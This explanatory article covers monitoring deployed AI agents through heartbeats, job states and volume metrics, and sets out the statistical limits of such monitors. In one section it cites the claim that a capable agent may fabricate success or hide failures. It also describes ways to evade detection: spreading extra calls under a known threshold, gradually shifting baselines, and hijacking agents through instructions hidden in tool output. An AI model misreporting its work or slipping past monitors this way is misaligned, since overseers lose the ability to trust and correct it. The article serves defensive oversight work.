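# Monitoring deployed AI agents through activity and volume metrics, and the limits of such monitoring

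## What activity and volume metrics record about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, calling an online service or sending a message. Operators rarely read every step of every run. They rely largely on activity and volume metrics, which measure whether, how long and how much an agent runs. Software can compute these metrics without reading anything the agent reads or writes. A typical dashboard shows whether the agent is connected, a list of jobs with their states, an uptime percentage and some running totals. Server operators have long used similar figures to find machines that have stopped working. It is less clear to what extent these figures can provide oversight signals for an agent, meaning measurements that give a person or a system reason to examine, stop or correct it. That depends on what each figure records and leaves out.

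### The loop inside an agent

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes an agent as a program that runs in a loop, with a language model deciding at each pass what to do next. The agent software sends the model the task and the history so far. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, giving the tool's name and arguments (for a payment tool, an amount and an account number). If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the history and begins another pass. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* mention sending an email to a colleague and completing a financial transaction as things a tool may do.

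The loop runs until the task is complete, a resource limit is reached or the surrounding platform intervenes. Nobody can say beforehand how many passes a task will need. Steinder and Franke point out that the loop's length, its path and the number of tokens it uses all depend on the model's choices along the way. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and providers usually bill for them.

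Telemetry is data that a running system sends out about itself. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for this data, distinguishes three main forms: metrics, which are measurements taken while a program runs; logs, which record single events; and traces, which follow one request through an application. For an agent, a trace is the ordered record of the steps in one run, with or without the text of each step. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses the example of a question to the Copilot assistant in the VS Code editor. The trace has a top-level entry for the agent's run, with one entry beneath it for each call to the model and one for each tool execution. OpenTelemetry calls these timed entries spans. Counting spans gives volume metrics, and their durations give latency.

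### Connection status and job state

Connection status comes from heartbeats rather than from the loop. Heartbeats are signals that an agent sends at fixed intervals to show that it is still connected. A control server records when the last one arrived and changes the agent's status if no other arrives before a timeout.

UiPath, which sells software robots that carry out scripted clerical tasks, documents a scheme of this kind for its control server, Orchestrator. A robot is "Available" when it is running no process and "Busy" when it is running one. It becomes "Unresponsive" when it and the server have not communicated for two minutes, a threshold that administrators can change, and "Disconnected" when its service is not running. Orchestrator displays the status from the robot's last heartbeat, so by default a robot that fails just after a heartbeat can look healthy for about two minutes.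 The robot's login details are also sent only with heartbeats. An older edition of the documentation lists the same four statuses and two-minute threshold.

A heartbeat reaches the server only if both the agent and its connection are working, so a connection fault can make a working agent appear unresponsive. In *UiPath Robot Connected On VM & Showing As Unresponsive In Orchestrator*, a post on UiPath's forum, a user reports that a test request to Orchestrator returned code 200, which means success, while Orchestrator still listed the robot as unresponsive. The user suspected that the heartbeats were timing out, but this is a single anecdote with no confirmed diagnosis. A hung agent can also appear healthy, because many programs send heartbeats from a separate process, which can keep running while the main loop hangs.

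Uptime, the share of a period in which the agent or service was available, is usually an aggregate of such signals. Job state is recorded separately for each unit of work, as queued, running, finished or failed. The scheduler marks a job as queued when it accepts the work and as running when an agent takes it up. The job then counts as finished if the agent's loop returns normally, and as failed if the loop crashes or exceeds its limits. The loop also returns normally when the model abandons the task halfway and writes a closing message, so that job counts as finished too unless someone has added a check of the result.

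Steinder and Franke, who work at IBM, place these measures in a history that includes the signals and exceptions operating systems used for programs that went wrong on one machine. When companies began running applications across many machines, platforms such as Kubernetes generalised the idea into health checks, including the liveness probe, which returns only yes or no. That answer was very useful because the software was deterministic, or close to it. A service that passed its tests and is still running will probably keep behaving as it did in them, and much the same is true of a robot that follows a script.

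Agents weaken that inference in several ways. The same input can lead to different behaviour. Agents also act on systems that the platform does not control, by sending emails, moving money or deleting records, and Steinder and Franke note that no existing operating-system abstraction separates actions that can be undone from those that cannot. They add that ordinary programs report their own status faithfully, whereas a sufficiently capable agent under pressure may fabricate success or hide evidence of failure. Steinder and Franke are arguing for a new kind of platform, which gives them a reason to emphasise the shortcomings of existing ones. Even so, a liveness probe gives only a yes-or-no answer about a process, with no information about the emails it sent.

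### Counting the work

The remaining metrics come from the loop. Throughput is the amount of work an agent handles per unit of time, measured in jobs, tool calls, requests or tokens. Latency is the time one operation takes, and the error rate is the share of operations that end in an error.

Software that follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* must report how long each operation took and, where the figure is readily available, should report the number of input and output tokens. It records both in histograms, which sort values into bands. The upper limit of each token band is four times that of the one before, so prompts of 1,100 and 4,000 tokens fall into the same band. Where a system reports both the tokens used and the tokens billed, the conventions require the billed number, which suggests that the metric is meant for tracking cost. *Inside the LLM Call*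 lists the uses of these measurements as estimating cost, finding prompts that consume too many tokens, detecting slowdowns and following patterns of usage.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires an operation that ends in an error to carry a label for the type of technical error, such as a timeout or the server code 500. It also recommends a field for the reason the model stopped writing, with values such as "stop" for an ordinary ending and "length" for an answer that hit the size limit.

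Tool-call counts can be too low without any sign that calls are missing. Applications often run tools directly from their own code, and automatic instrumentation may not cover them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to instrument those tools by hand, but if a developer forgets one, its calls leave no span and are not counted.

Products add their own counts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exports the number of sessions, lines of code modified, pull requests, commits, tokens, and permission decisions about its code-editing tools, as well as cost in dollars. Anthropic classifies these as metrics, individual prompts, requests, errors and tool results as log events, and the spans of each interaction as traces. An empty chart may mean that the agent is idle or that the export is broken. For administrators who have set up the export but receive no data, Anthropic recommends a debug log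 in which Claude Code reports exporter failures.

### Where operators take the measurements

An operator can measure an agent at several points between the model and the outside world, and the same run yields different numbers at each.

| Place | What an operator can measure there | What stays out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, tokens, errors and response times; the text of prompts and replies also passes through | Whether a tool ran as the model requested, and what it changed; calls to other providers |
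| Agent software | Model calls, tool calls, durations and job states | Events after a tool has returned; tools without instrumentation |
| Gateway (a relay for traffic to models or tools) | Requests, tokens and errors for each agent or team | Traffic that takes another route; work inside the agent's machine |
| Host machine | Processor load, memory, running processes, file changes | The purpose of a process; changes on remote systems |
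| Network | Destinations, number of connections, bytes and timing | Text inside encrypted connections; actions that stay on the machine |

Most of the metrics above come from the agent software. Anthropic's kit for building agents is typical. According to Anthropic, it starts Claude Code as a separate process, which records each model request and tool execution and sends the data directly to the operator's collector. Recording inside the agent software gives the fullest picture of the agent's loop, but it also makes the record depend on the software being monitored, because telemetry stops when the process crashes.

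An agent's telemetry may name the wrong provider for the model it is using. OpenTelemetry tells developers to fill in the provider's name based on the instrumentation's "best knowledge" and warns that the actual provider may differ, since many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them on to other companies' models. To be certain, an operator has to compare the agent's telemetry with records from the gateway or the provider.

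None of the five places contains a record of an action's final effect on somebody else's system. If an agent makes a payment, the bank or payment company has the authoritative record of where the money went. The agent's trace contains only what the payment tool returned.

### Whether standard telemetry includes the text

The OpenTelemetry conventions have fields for content, meaning what an agent read, wrote and passed to its tools, but software that follows the conventions should leave those fields empty by default. Instructions, user messages, model outputs, and the arguments and results of tool calls are all opt-in, while the tool's name is a recommended field. An operator who keeps the defaults can therefore see that an agent called a tool named, for example, "issue_refund", how long the call took and whether it raised an error, but not how much money it moved or to whom.

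By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the content of prompts and outputs, which is often sensitive and often large. It also cites storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and to user data. Developers who want to keep the content have two options. They can write it into the trace, which suits test environments and settings where privacy rules allow it. Or they can store it separately, under its own access controls, and put a reference to it in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends this second option for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

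The conventions still have the status "Development", so details may change. OpenTelemetry's short notice *Moved* points to a new repository for the current text. According to TrueFoundry, a vendor in this market, the event that carries chat history, inputs and outputs is still opt-in after the move.

Products can differ from the standard's default. Copilot in VS Code follows it, exporting only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations unless a separate setting turns on the collection of content. Cowork, another agent from Anthropic, exports events that include user prompts and model responses once an organisation has set up monitoring. If a company says only that it oversees an agent through "telemetry", readers therefore can't tell whether anyone could read what the agent did.

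### An hour of refunds

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and each request is one job. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the return, calls the payment tool and writes a confirmation, with smaller lookups in between. It is scheduled to send a heartbeat to the control server every minute. In one hour, the server receives 60 heartbeats, the agent finishes all 12 jobs, and the trace contains 240 tool calls.

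Simple division gives the dashboard figures. Uptime, estimated from heartbeats, is 60/60, or 100%. Throughput is 12 jobs an hour, or 4 tool calls a minute. The agent made 240/12 = 20 calls per job. The failure rate is 0/12, or 0%. If the agent handles one job at a time, jobs average at most five minutes, and each call takes about 15 seconds, including the model's reasoning before it.

A second hour might be identical except that the account number in every call to the payment tool belongs to someone other than the customer. The accounts exist, so the payment service accepts each transfer and returns a receipt. The agent reads the receipt, confirms the refund to the customer and ends the job.

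| | First hour | Second hour |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats received, of those due | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Uptime | 100% | 100% |
| Jobs finished | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Failure rate | 0% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 240 | 240 |
| Calls per job | 20 | 20 |
| Refunds that reached the customer | 12 | 0 |

Only the last row differs between the two hours, and the dashboard doesn't show it. No alarm threshold on the other rows can separate the hours, because their values are the same in both. Token counts might differ slightly if one account number splits into more tokens than another, but that difference is unrelated to whose account it is. The second hour consists of silent failures, which produce no error, crash or failed job state.

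*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) gives an example of a gradual decline in quality that activity metrics would miss. A model might return a thousand well-formed responses in a row while their quality starts to decline around the five-hundredth, and a monitor that records success codes and token counts would show nothing unusual. The example is hypothetical and comes from a company preprint presenting the company's own reliability score. That score goes beyond activity metrics by combining infrastructure signals with measures of output quality, such as consistency and coherence.

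In the refund example, customers who receive no money will write again, and incoming requests will rise some days later. Volume can therefore reveal the harm, but only after the transfers have gone through. An operator could also count refunds per destination account, which would expose the second hour quickly if all 12 transfers went to one account. But that count depends on content, because software has to read an argument of the tool call to compute it, and the default settings of the OpenTelemetry conventions would not supply that data.

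In this example, the dashboard omits both content and intent. The content includes the customer's message, the order record, the account number in the payment call and the confirmation. Intent is the goal that an action serves, which covers both the goal the shop assigned and the goal the agent pursued. The shop assigned the agent to return the customer's money. The agent may have pursued that goal and miscopied the account number, or it may have followed instructions that a fraudster hid in a message. Someone who reads the payment call will find the wrong account number but will have to infer the reason for it from the rest of the trace.

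A side effect is a change an agent makes in the world that its task did not ask for, such as putting money in a stranger's account. Side effects can also accompany a correct result. For example, an agent might refund the right customer but, to get the payment through, overwrite the bank details the shop has on file. A check on whether the refund arrived would pass, so someone has to compare the customer's record before and after the job to find the altered details.

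### Three uses of a metric

Operators put the same number to different uses, and the evidence that would justify one use may be worthless for another.

The simplest use of these metrics is to tell whether an agent is running. The refund dashboard is adequate for this in both hours, since it shows that the agent was connected, took up work and completed its loops. A missed heartbeat or a stalled queue is good reason to restart something. Errors such as a late or false "Unresponsive" status do occur, but their causes are known, and an administrator can reduce them by adjusting the timeout.

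Metrics can also help an operator choose which runs to examine by comparing them with a baseline, the range of values treated as normal for the agent. If refund jobs usually take about 20 tool calls, a job with 200 deserves a look, although the cause may just be a complicated order. How useful such a rule is depends on how many bad runs depart from the baseline and on the false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that it flags. The statistics of rare events limit both. The rule would flag no jobs in the second hour of the refund example, because each took a normal number of calls. The operator also needs to be able to read what happened in a selected run, but under the default settings its trace contains no messages or arguments. The separate storage that OpenTelemetry describes for production systems would provide them if someone had set it up before the run.

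The most demanding use is judging whether an agent's actions were acceptable. This normally requires a content monitor, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model that reads the agent's content or reasoning. For the refunds, a fixed rule that compares the account number in each payment call with the one on the order would be enough. When the trace doesn't show the harm, as with the overwritten bank details, the monitor also needs access to the system the agent changed.

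## What a count can and cannot distinguish

An agent with eight tools that makes 20 calls in a job can make them in 8^20 different sequences, more than a quintillion, even ignoring the arguments. A dashboard that keeps only the total shows 20 for all of them, so an alarm rule based on that total can't distinguish between them. Engineers can't change this by moving the threshold or replacing it with a trained classifier, because the total is still the only input.

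Heartbeats have the same weakness. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud that applications detected while the system's failure detectors reported good health. In one type of incident, a virtual machine lost its outside network connection, perhaps because of a driver bug, but its heartbeats kept arriving because they travelled through a program on the host machine. The management software that received them took no action until a customer complained.

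*Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 failures in five widely used open-source systems. In each case, a process kept running but lost some of its functions. In 48 of them, a function was stuck while the heartbeat module could still respond in time. Another 15 were silent and led to lost or corrupted data, inconsistencies or wrong results. For example, Mesos, which manages clusters of machines, could delete users' persistent data while clearing out old working directories. Lou and colleagues note that silent failures are hard to detect without a detailed specification of correct behaviour. Because they sampled critical bug reports and excluded complete crashes, their percentages don't show how common partial failures are. *Efficient Exposure of Partial Failure Bugs in Distributed Systems* (Wu, Pan and Huang,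 2024) reports 20 new bugs of this type in the latest releases of six heavily tested systems.

### A ceiling on every detector

Some values of a metric usually occur in both harmful and harmless runs, but in different proportions. A runaway job might stop at 20 calls, though 200 is more likely. The more the two distributions overlap, the less well a detector can tell harmful runs from harmless ones.

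Let P₀ be the distribution of the metric over harmless runs, meaning the probability of each value, and let P₁ be its distribution over harmful runs. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₁, P₀), is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of values. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, apply a standard result about statistical tests to agent monitors:

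TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P₁, P₀)

Here TPR is the true-positive rate, or sensitivity: the share of harmful runs that the detector flags. FPR is the false-positive rate.

A detector raises an alarm for some set of values, such as all counts above 12,000. Its true-positive rate is the probability of that set under P₁, and its false-positive rate is the probability of the same set under P₀. The difference between the rates is therefore the gap between the two probabilities for one set, so it cannot exceed the largest such gap over all sets, which is the total variation distance. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses a version of this bound that also covers detectors that flag a given value only some of the time, at random.

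The distance lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the two distributions are identical, and every detector flags harmful and harmless runs at the same rate. At 1 they do not overlap, and a perfect detector is possible. Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, show that the difference in probability is largest for the set of all values that are more probable under one distribution than under the other. They also show that applying a function to the data can never increase the distance. Smoothing a count or turning it into a risk score therefore cannot restore a difference that the count has lost. Cao and colleagues point out that the bound covers everything the monitor receives, including reference data, so historical records do not raise it either.

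### A loop and a single deletion

Suppose an agent's daily tool calls follow a normal distribution with a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 800, so that about two days in three fall between 9,200 and 10,800 calls. Suppose also that harm adds a fixed number of calls to the day, which moves the bell curve to the right without changing its width. Devroye and colleagues cite an exact formula for the total variation distance between the original and shifted curves, 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where d is the shift in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

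An agent stuck in a loop that makes 4,000 extra calls raises the mean by 4,000/800 = 5 standard deviations. The formula gives 2Φ(2.5) − 1, or about 0.99. The best threshold is midway between the two means, at 12,000 calls, and it flags 99.4% of days with a loop and 0.6% of ordinary days.

A single destructive call, such as one that deletes a customer database, moves the mean by 1/800 = 0.00125 standard deviations, so the bound is about 0.0005. The table adds a case between these extremes. Its last column shows the performance of a rule that flags every day with more than 11,861 calls, a threshold that 1% of ordinary days exceed.

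| Extra calls in the day | Shift in standard deviations | Total variation distance | Share of such days flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.99 | 99.6% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.00125 | 0.0005 | 1.003% |

Detectors can fall well short of the bound. With 400 extra calls, the bound allows a detector with a 1% false-positive rate to flag 21% of the affected days, but the actual figure is 3.4%. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026), a privacy paper, makes the general point that the bound is loose when the false-positive rate is small. Agent operators generally need small false-positive rates, so the distance is an optimistic guide to what they can detect.

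The bound first drew attention in AI in the debate over detecting machine-written text. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) argued that detection becomes harder as models write more like people, and that an adversary can deliberately reduce the distance. The second point also applies to agents. An attacker who controls an agent and knows that the threshold is 11,861 can spread 4,000 extra calls over ten days, at 400 a day.

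*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that even a small distance between two distributions grows towards 1 as a detector collects more independent samples. Averaging over days does the same for counts, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of days. If the agent makes 400 extra calls every day, the average over 100 days is 5 standard deviations above the baseline. The operator can then detect an attack spread over many days, provided that it lasts long enough and the operator knows the true baseline. At one extra call a day, reaching the same level would take 16 million days, or almost 44,000 years. Averaging also doesn't help detect a harmful action that happens only once, such as a database deletion.

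### Ten harmful sessions in 100,000

Even when harm causes a large shift in volume, most flagged sessions can be harmless because harm is rare. Suppose 10 of an operator's 100,000 agent sessions are harmful, and a volume screen flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 9 harmful sessions and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is harmful. People tend to expect a much higher share because they overlook how rare harm is, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

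*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) examines how the rarity of intrusions limits software that looks for them. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users that produced 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, the site would get 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms by then. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, and relied instead on research into operators of power stations, mills and ships, which suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

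Ignoring a detector's alarms makes it useless, but acting on every alarm is expensive. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting makes more sense against an intruder who needs days to do damage than against an agent that can delete a database in one call.

Another option is to send flagged sessions to a content monitor, a person or program that reads each one before anyone acts on it. In the example, the monitor would read 1,009 sessions instead of 100,000 and could still find 9 of the 10 harmful ones. A random sample of the same size would contain 0.1 harmful sessions on average. Screening also reduces the monitor's false alarms. Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If it read every session, it would raise 9.5 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If it read only the flagged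 sessions, it would raise about 8.6 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so almost half would be correct. This assumes that the monitor's error rates are the same on flagged sessions as on others. They may be higher, since sessions with unusual volume are often long.

The whole gain depends on the screen's 90% sensitivity. By the bound, a screen can have that sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate only if the total variation distance is at least 0.89. For the daily counts above, harmful activity would have to add about 2,900 calls to reach that distance. If harmful activity leaves volume unchanged, the distance is 0 and the screen flags harmful sessions at the same 1% rate as harmless ones.

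| Expected number of sessions | Harm raises volume | Harm leaves volume unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless and flagged | 999.9 | 999.9 |
| Harmful and missed | 1 | 9.9 |

The screen still passes on 1,000 sessions, so the monitor is as busy as before. But about nine times out of ten, none of the 1,000 is harmful, and even a perfect monitor will find nothing. An operator who concludes that no sessions were harmful will miss all 10 that were. About 99.99% of the sessions the screen did not flag are harmless, but this doesn't show that the screen works, because the same share of all sessions is harmless. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are rare, a detector that raises no alarm is almost always right, however poor it is.

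A random sample of 1,000 sessions would catch as much harm in this second case, and it would also support a rough estimate of how common harm is across all sessions, whatever form it takes. If a perfect monitor found no harm in the sample, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of sessions were harmful, which still allows for nearly 300 in 100,000. Even so, an operator who can review 1,000 sessions has good reason to choose some of them at random.

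### Totals over many agents

Operators often chart only the total count for a whole fleet of agents. If 100 agents like the one above have daily counts that vary independently, their total has a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 800 × √100 = 8,000. The loop's 4,000 extra calls were 5 standard deviations for the single agent but are half a standard deviation of the total, so the bound falls from 0.99 to 0.20. If all the agents serve the same customers, their busy days will tend to coincide and the total will vary more. If their counts are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 80,000 and the bound is 0.02. The missing calls from an agent that stalls can also offset the extra calls from one that loops.

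Adding up days has a similar effect. Over 30 independent days, the standard deviation of a single agent's total is about 4,400 calls, so a one-day loop adds less than one standard deviation and the bound is 0.35.

A small change that affects every agent is easier to see in the total than in the separate counts. If each of the 100 agents makes 400 extra calls, perhaps because of a faulty update, no single count rises by more than half a standard deviation, but the total rises by 40,000 calls, or 5 standard deviations. An operator who keeps both the separate counts and the total can look for either pattern, but the separate counts cannot be recovered from the total alone.

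Combining judgements across the steps of a session raises the related issue of what Axelsson calls the unit of analysis, the amount of data a detector examines before classifying it. He fixed the unit at ten audit records and conceded that he had skirted the issue. The choice makes a large difference for agents. If a detector classifies each tool call with a false-positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless 20-call sessions. A vendor that advertises a 1% rate therefore has to specify whether the rate is per call, per session or per day.

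### Baselines that move

The mean of 10,000 calls came from an earlier period, and a new model version, type of task or group of users can change an agent's count overnight. If the operator keeps the threshold of 11,861 calls and a new model makes 2,000 more calls a day for the same work, an ordinary day averages 12,000 calls and the rule flags 57% of ordinary days. The operator will soon notice the extra alarms. If the new model instead makes 2,000 fewer calls, a day with the 4,000-call loop averages 12,000, and the rule flags only 57% of such days instead of 99.6%. Nothing alerts the operator to this loss of sensitivity.

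Cao and colleagues encountered false alarms in experiments with programs that AI agents had written to play arcade games and run a simulated web service. A monitor that had learned normal ranges from 20 reference runs rarely raised an alarm while conditions stayed the same. But when the researchers changed the environment in ways that left a program working, the monitor raised an alarm in 52% to 69% of cases. Although it tracked a wider range of statistics than volume, it was much better at detecting change than at identifying whether the change did any damage.

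Recalculating the baseline over a moving window keeps the threshold from going stale but allows slow changes to pass as normal. If an agent's volume grows by 20 calls a day and the baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, today's count exceeds the baseline by only 310 calls on average, about 0.4 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm on a given day rises from 1% to less than 3%. After 200 days the agent is making 4,000 extra calls a day, as many as the loop. An attacker can also cause such a drift deliberately, gradually training the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary. Axelsson lists this among the drawbacks of anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a user or machine as suspect. An operator can catch slow changes by also comparing the current baseline with a fixed one from months earlier, but this causes more alarms after every legitimate change.

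There may also be no single baseline. Garland studied this problem for software that tries to detect AI-written student essays. Students write differently, and the assessor does not know how any particular student normally writes. In his example, the writing of 10% of students lies within a distance of 0.05 of AI output. A detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays must flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 7.5% of honest essays on average. If the university requires a false-positive rate below 1% for every student, including the one who writes most like the AI, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI-written essays. Garland chose these figures to illustrate the trade-off and did not measure them.

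Like that student, an agent user can be flagged for legitimate work. An accountant who reconciles thousands of transactions at the end of each month may generate activity that looks like a runaway loop, and a threshold low enough to catch loops elsewhere will keep flagging it. A pooled threshold can also miss unusual activity by light users. An agent that normally makes 2,000 calls a day can triple its volume and stay far below the threshold of 11,861. Separate baselines for each user and task would help with both problems, much as Garland suggests building a profile of each student from several pieces of work. But new users have no history from which to build a baseline, and existing histories become less relevant when the model changes.

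### Finer measures and narrower permissions

Operators who don't record content can still log more than totals, including the name of each tool, the order and timing of the calls, and the servers the agent contacted. A total is computed from these records, so by the result that Devroye and colleagues prove, the records separate harmful from harmless runs at least as well as the total does, and they can do it much better.

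The destructive call is easier to detect if the monitor counts only calls to the deletion tool and deletions are normally rare. If the agent makes a harmless deletion about once in 100 days, at random, a rule that flags every day with a deletion catches every day with a destructive one and has a false-positive rate of about 1%. The difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate is about 0.99, whereas the same call changed the distribution of total calls by 0.0005. If the agent makes about 100 deletions a day, one more changes the distribution of deletion counts by only about 0.04, and if the destructive call replaces a legitimate deletion, the count doesn't change.

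Operators can make an event rare by forbidding it. If an agent has no permission to delete anything, each refused attempt leaves a record. A count of these refusals is easier to interpret than a count of deletions, because harmless runs should produce very few refusals. This resembles what Axelsson calls signature detection, in which someone decides in advance what behaviour is undesirable. It avoids much of the trouble with baselines, but it detects only behaviour that someone thought to forbid. Axelsson describes a large test of signature detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. A count of refusals would similarly miss harm that an agent does through a permitted tool.

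Order and timing carry information too. Axelsson also reviewed a study by Warrender and colleagues that tested detectors on short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. One detector came close to his standard of 70% detection with one false alarm in 100,000 events, though he cautioned that the result was difficult to generalise. In the Azure incidents with disconnected machines, Huang and colleagues found that network traffic counters inside the virtual machine dropped soon after the fault began, while the manager still listed the machine as healthy. These counters are also volume metrics, but they measure the function that failed. Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several aspects of a system's health instead of depending on a heartbeat.

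Lou and colleagues built a tool that writes small test programs. Each one repeats a risky operation of the main program, such as writing to disk, and checks that it still works. The tests caught 20 of 22 real failures that the researchers reproduced, while the best detector written by hand caught 11. The tests work because most partial failures either stop something from making progress or raise an explicit error, but a mistaken payment does neither.

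The choice of measures matters a good deal. When Cao and colleagues supplemented the checks in one game with statistics relevant to each change, the share of failures missed fell from 52% to 4%. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics left it at 50%. A random set of 32 statistics did as well as the relevant ones, which is encouraging for operators who can't predict what will go wrong. But adding too many measures can cause false alarms. When Cao and colleagues asked an AI agent to write monitors that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms in 99.8% of unchanged runs. Similarly, 50 independent measures with a false-positive rate of 1% each will together flag about 40% of harmless runs. To keep the combined rate at 1%, the operator has to set each measure's rate at about 0.02%, which makes each one less sensitive.

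None of these finer measures would distinguish the shop's misdirected refunds from correct ones, because in both cases the agent had permission to call the payment tool and called it at the same point in the job, on the same server.

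## Experiments with detectors that read telemetry or content

Several research groups have tested detectors on recorded agent runs. They usually collect harmless and harmful runs, give a classifier some of the data about each run, and count its mistakes. The most informative experiments use the same runs throughout and change only which data the classifier receives.

Many of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the detector ranks every harmful run above every harmless one. AUROC doesn't depend on how common harm is, so when harm is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its AUROC is high.

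### The same tool calls with and without their text

*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares metadata with content for detecting attacks in sessions that used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The main dataset has 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked sessions, drawn from 80 tasks such as managing files, calendars and databases. In each attack, someone changed the arguments the agent passed to a tool, the results the tool returned, or both.

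The metadata for each call consisted of the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of the arguments, which can reveal whether two calls had the same arguments but not what they were. For the content version, a small language model converted the text of the arguments and the response into lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A neural network that used the links between calls reached an AUROC of 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with content. XGBoost, a simpler method that combines many small decision trees, reached 0.975 with content.

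The metadata figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.11 over three repetitions. Zavrak concludes that no architecture can do much better with metadata, but the main comparison of architectures used content, so this claim has less support than the gap.

Scores also depended heavily on how the data was split. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training and test sets. Since each task has its own typical tools, a classifier can learn to recognise tasks instead of attacks. One network scored 0.90 on metadata with a random split, but only 0.64 when Zavrak kept all sessions of a task on the same side of the split. For content, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The lower figures are therefore a better guide for an operator whose agent takes on new tasks.

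Even with access to content, the network missed many attacks that changed only an argument. In one test, it caught 37% of these, compared with 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results. The shop's misdirected refunds are of this type, and they are hard to detect because a model that compares meanings cannot easily distinguish one account number from another.

XGBoost flagged 93% of attacked sessions and 7% of harmless ones. In 100,000 sessions, 10 of them attacked, those rates would give about 9 correct alarms and about 7,000 false ones. The detector examines a session after it has ended, so it can't prevent the attacks it detects, and a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt a job.

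Metadata is more useful when an attack changes which tools the agent calls. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied agents that followed an attacker's instructions in a tool's output. To send data to the attacker, a hijacked agent must call a tool that can send it. On AgentDrift, a large synthetic dataset, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.88 without reading any text. It used the number of calls to each tool and ten other features, such as session length and the share of calls that write data.

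Even so, if 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of that classifier's alarms would be real, or one for every 12 false alarms. That percentage ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending on how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also examined eleven published evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None varied that share.

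None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift, whether or not they read text, ranked sessions from a second benchmark, AgentDojo, better than chance. One text-based detector scored 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues both trained and tested it on AgentDojo, but they traced such results partly to superficial clues, such as fixed phrases in the attacks. Zavrak's content scores may have a similar weakness. All the attacks in the main dataset targeted a single model, while the harmless sessions came from eight, so a classifier could have learned something about that model's style.

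AlignmentCheck did transfer. It gives a language model the user's request and the names and arguments of the agent's tool calls, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It needed no training on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. However, with its published decision rule and an open model, fewer than one in ten alarms would indicate a real attack at a 2% attack rate.

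### Failures without an attacker

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 98% accuracy using XGBoost on 16 features of each trace. This is among the most encouraging results for telemetry, but it depends heavily on what counted as a failure.

The 98% comes from a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools. The researchers ran it on 525 prompts with each combination of three language models and three sets of instructions, for a total of 4,725 traces. The paper gives the total as 4,275, probably a transposition error, since its class counts also add up to 4,725. The features included token use, latency and the numbers of steps, agents and tools. Some features came from the prompts, so the test was not limited to volume metrics.

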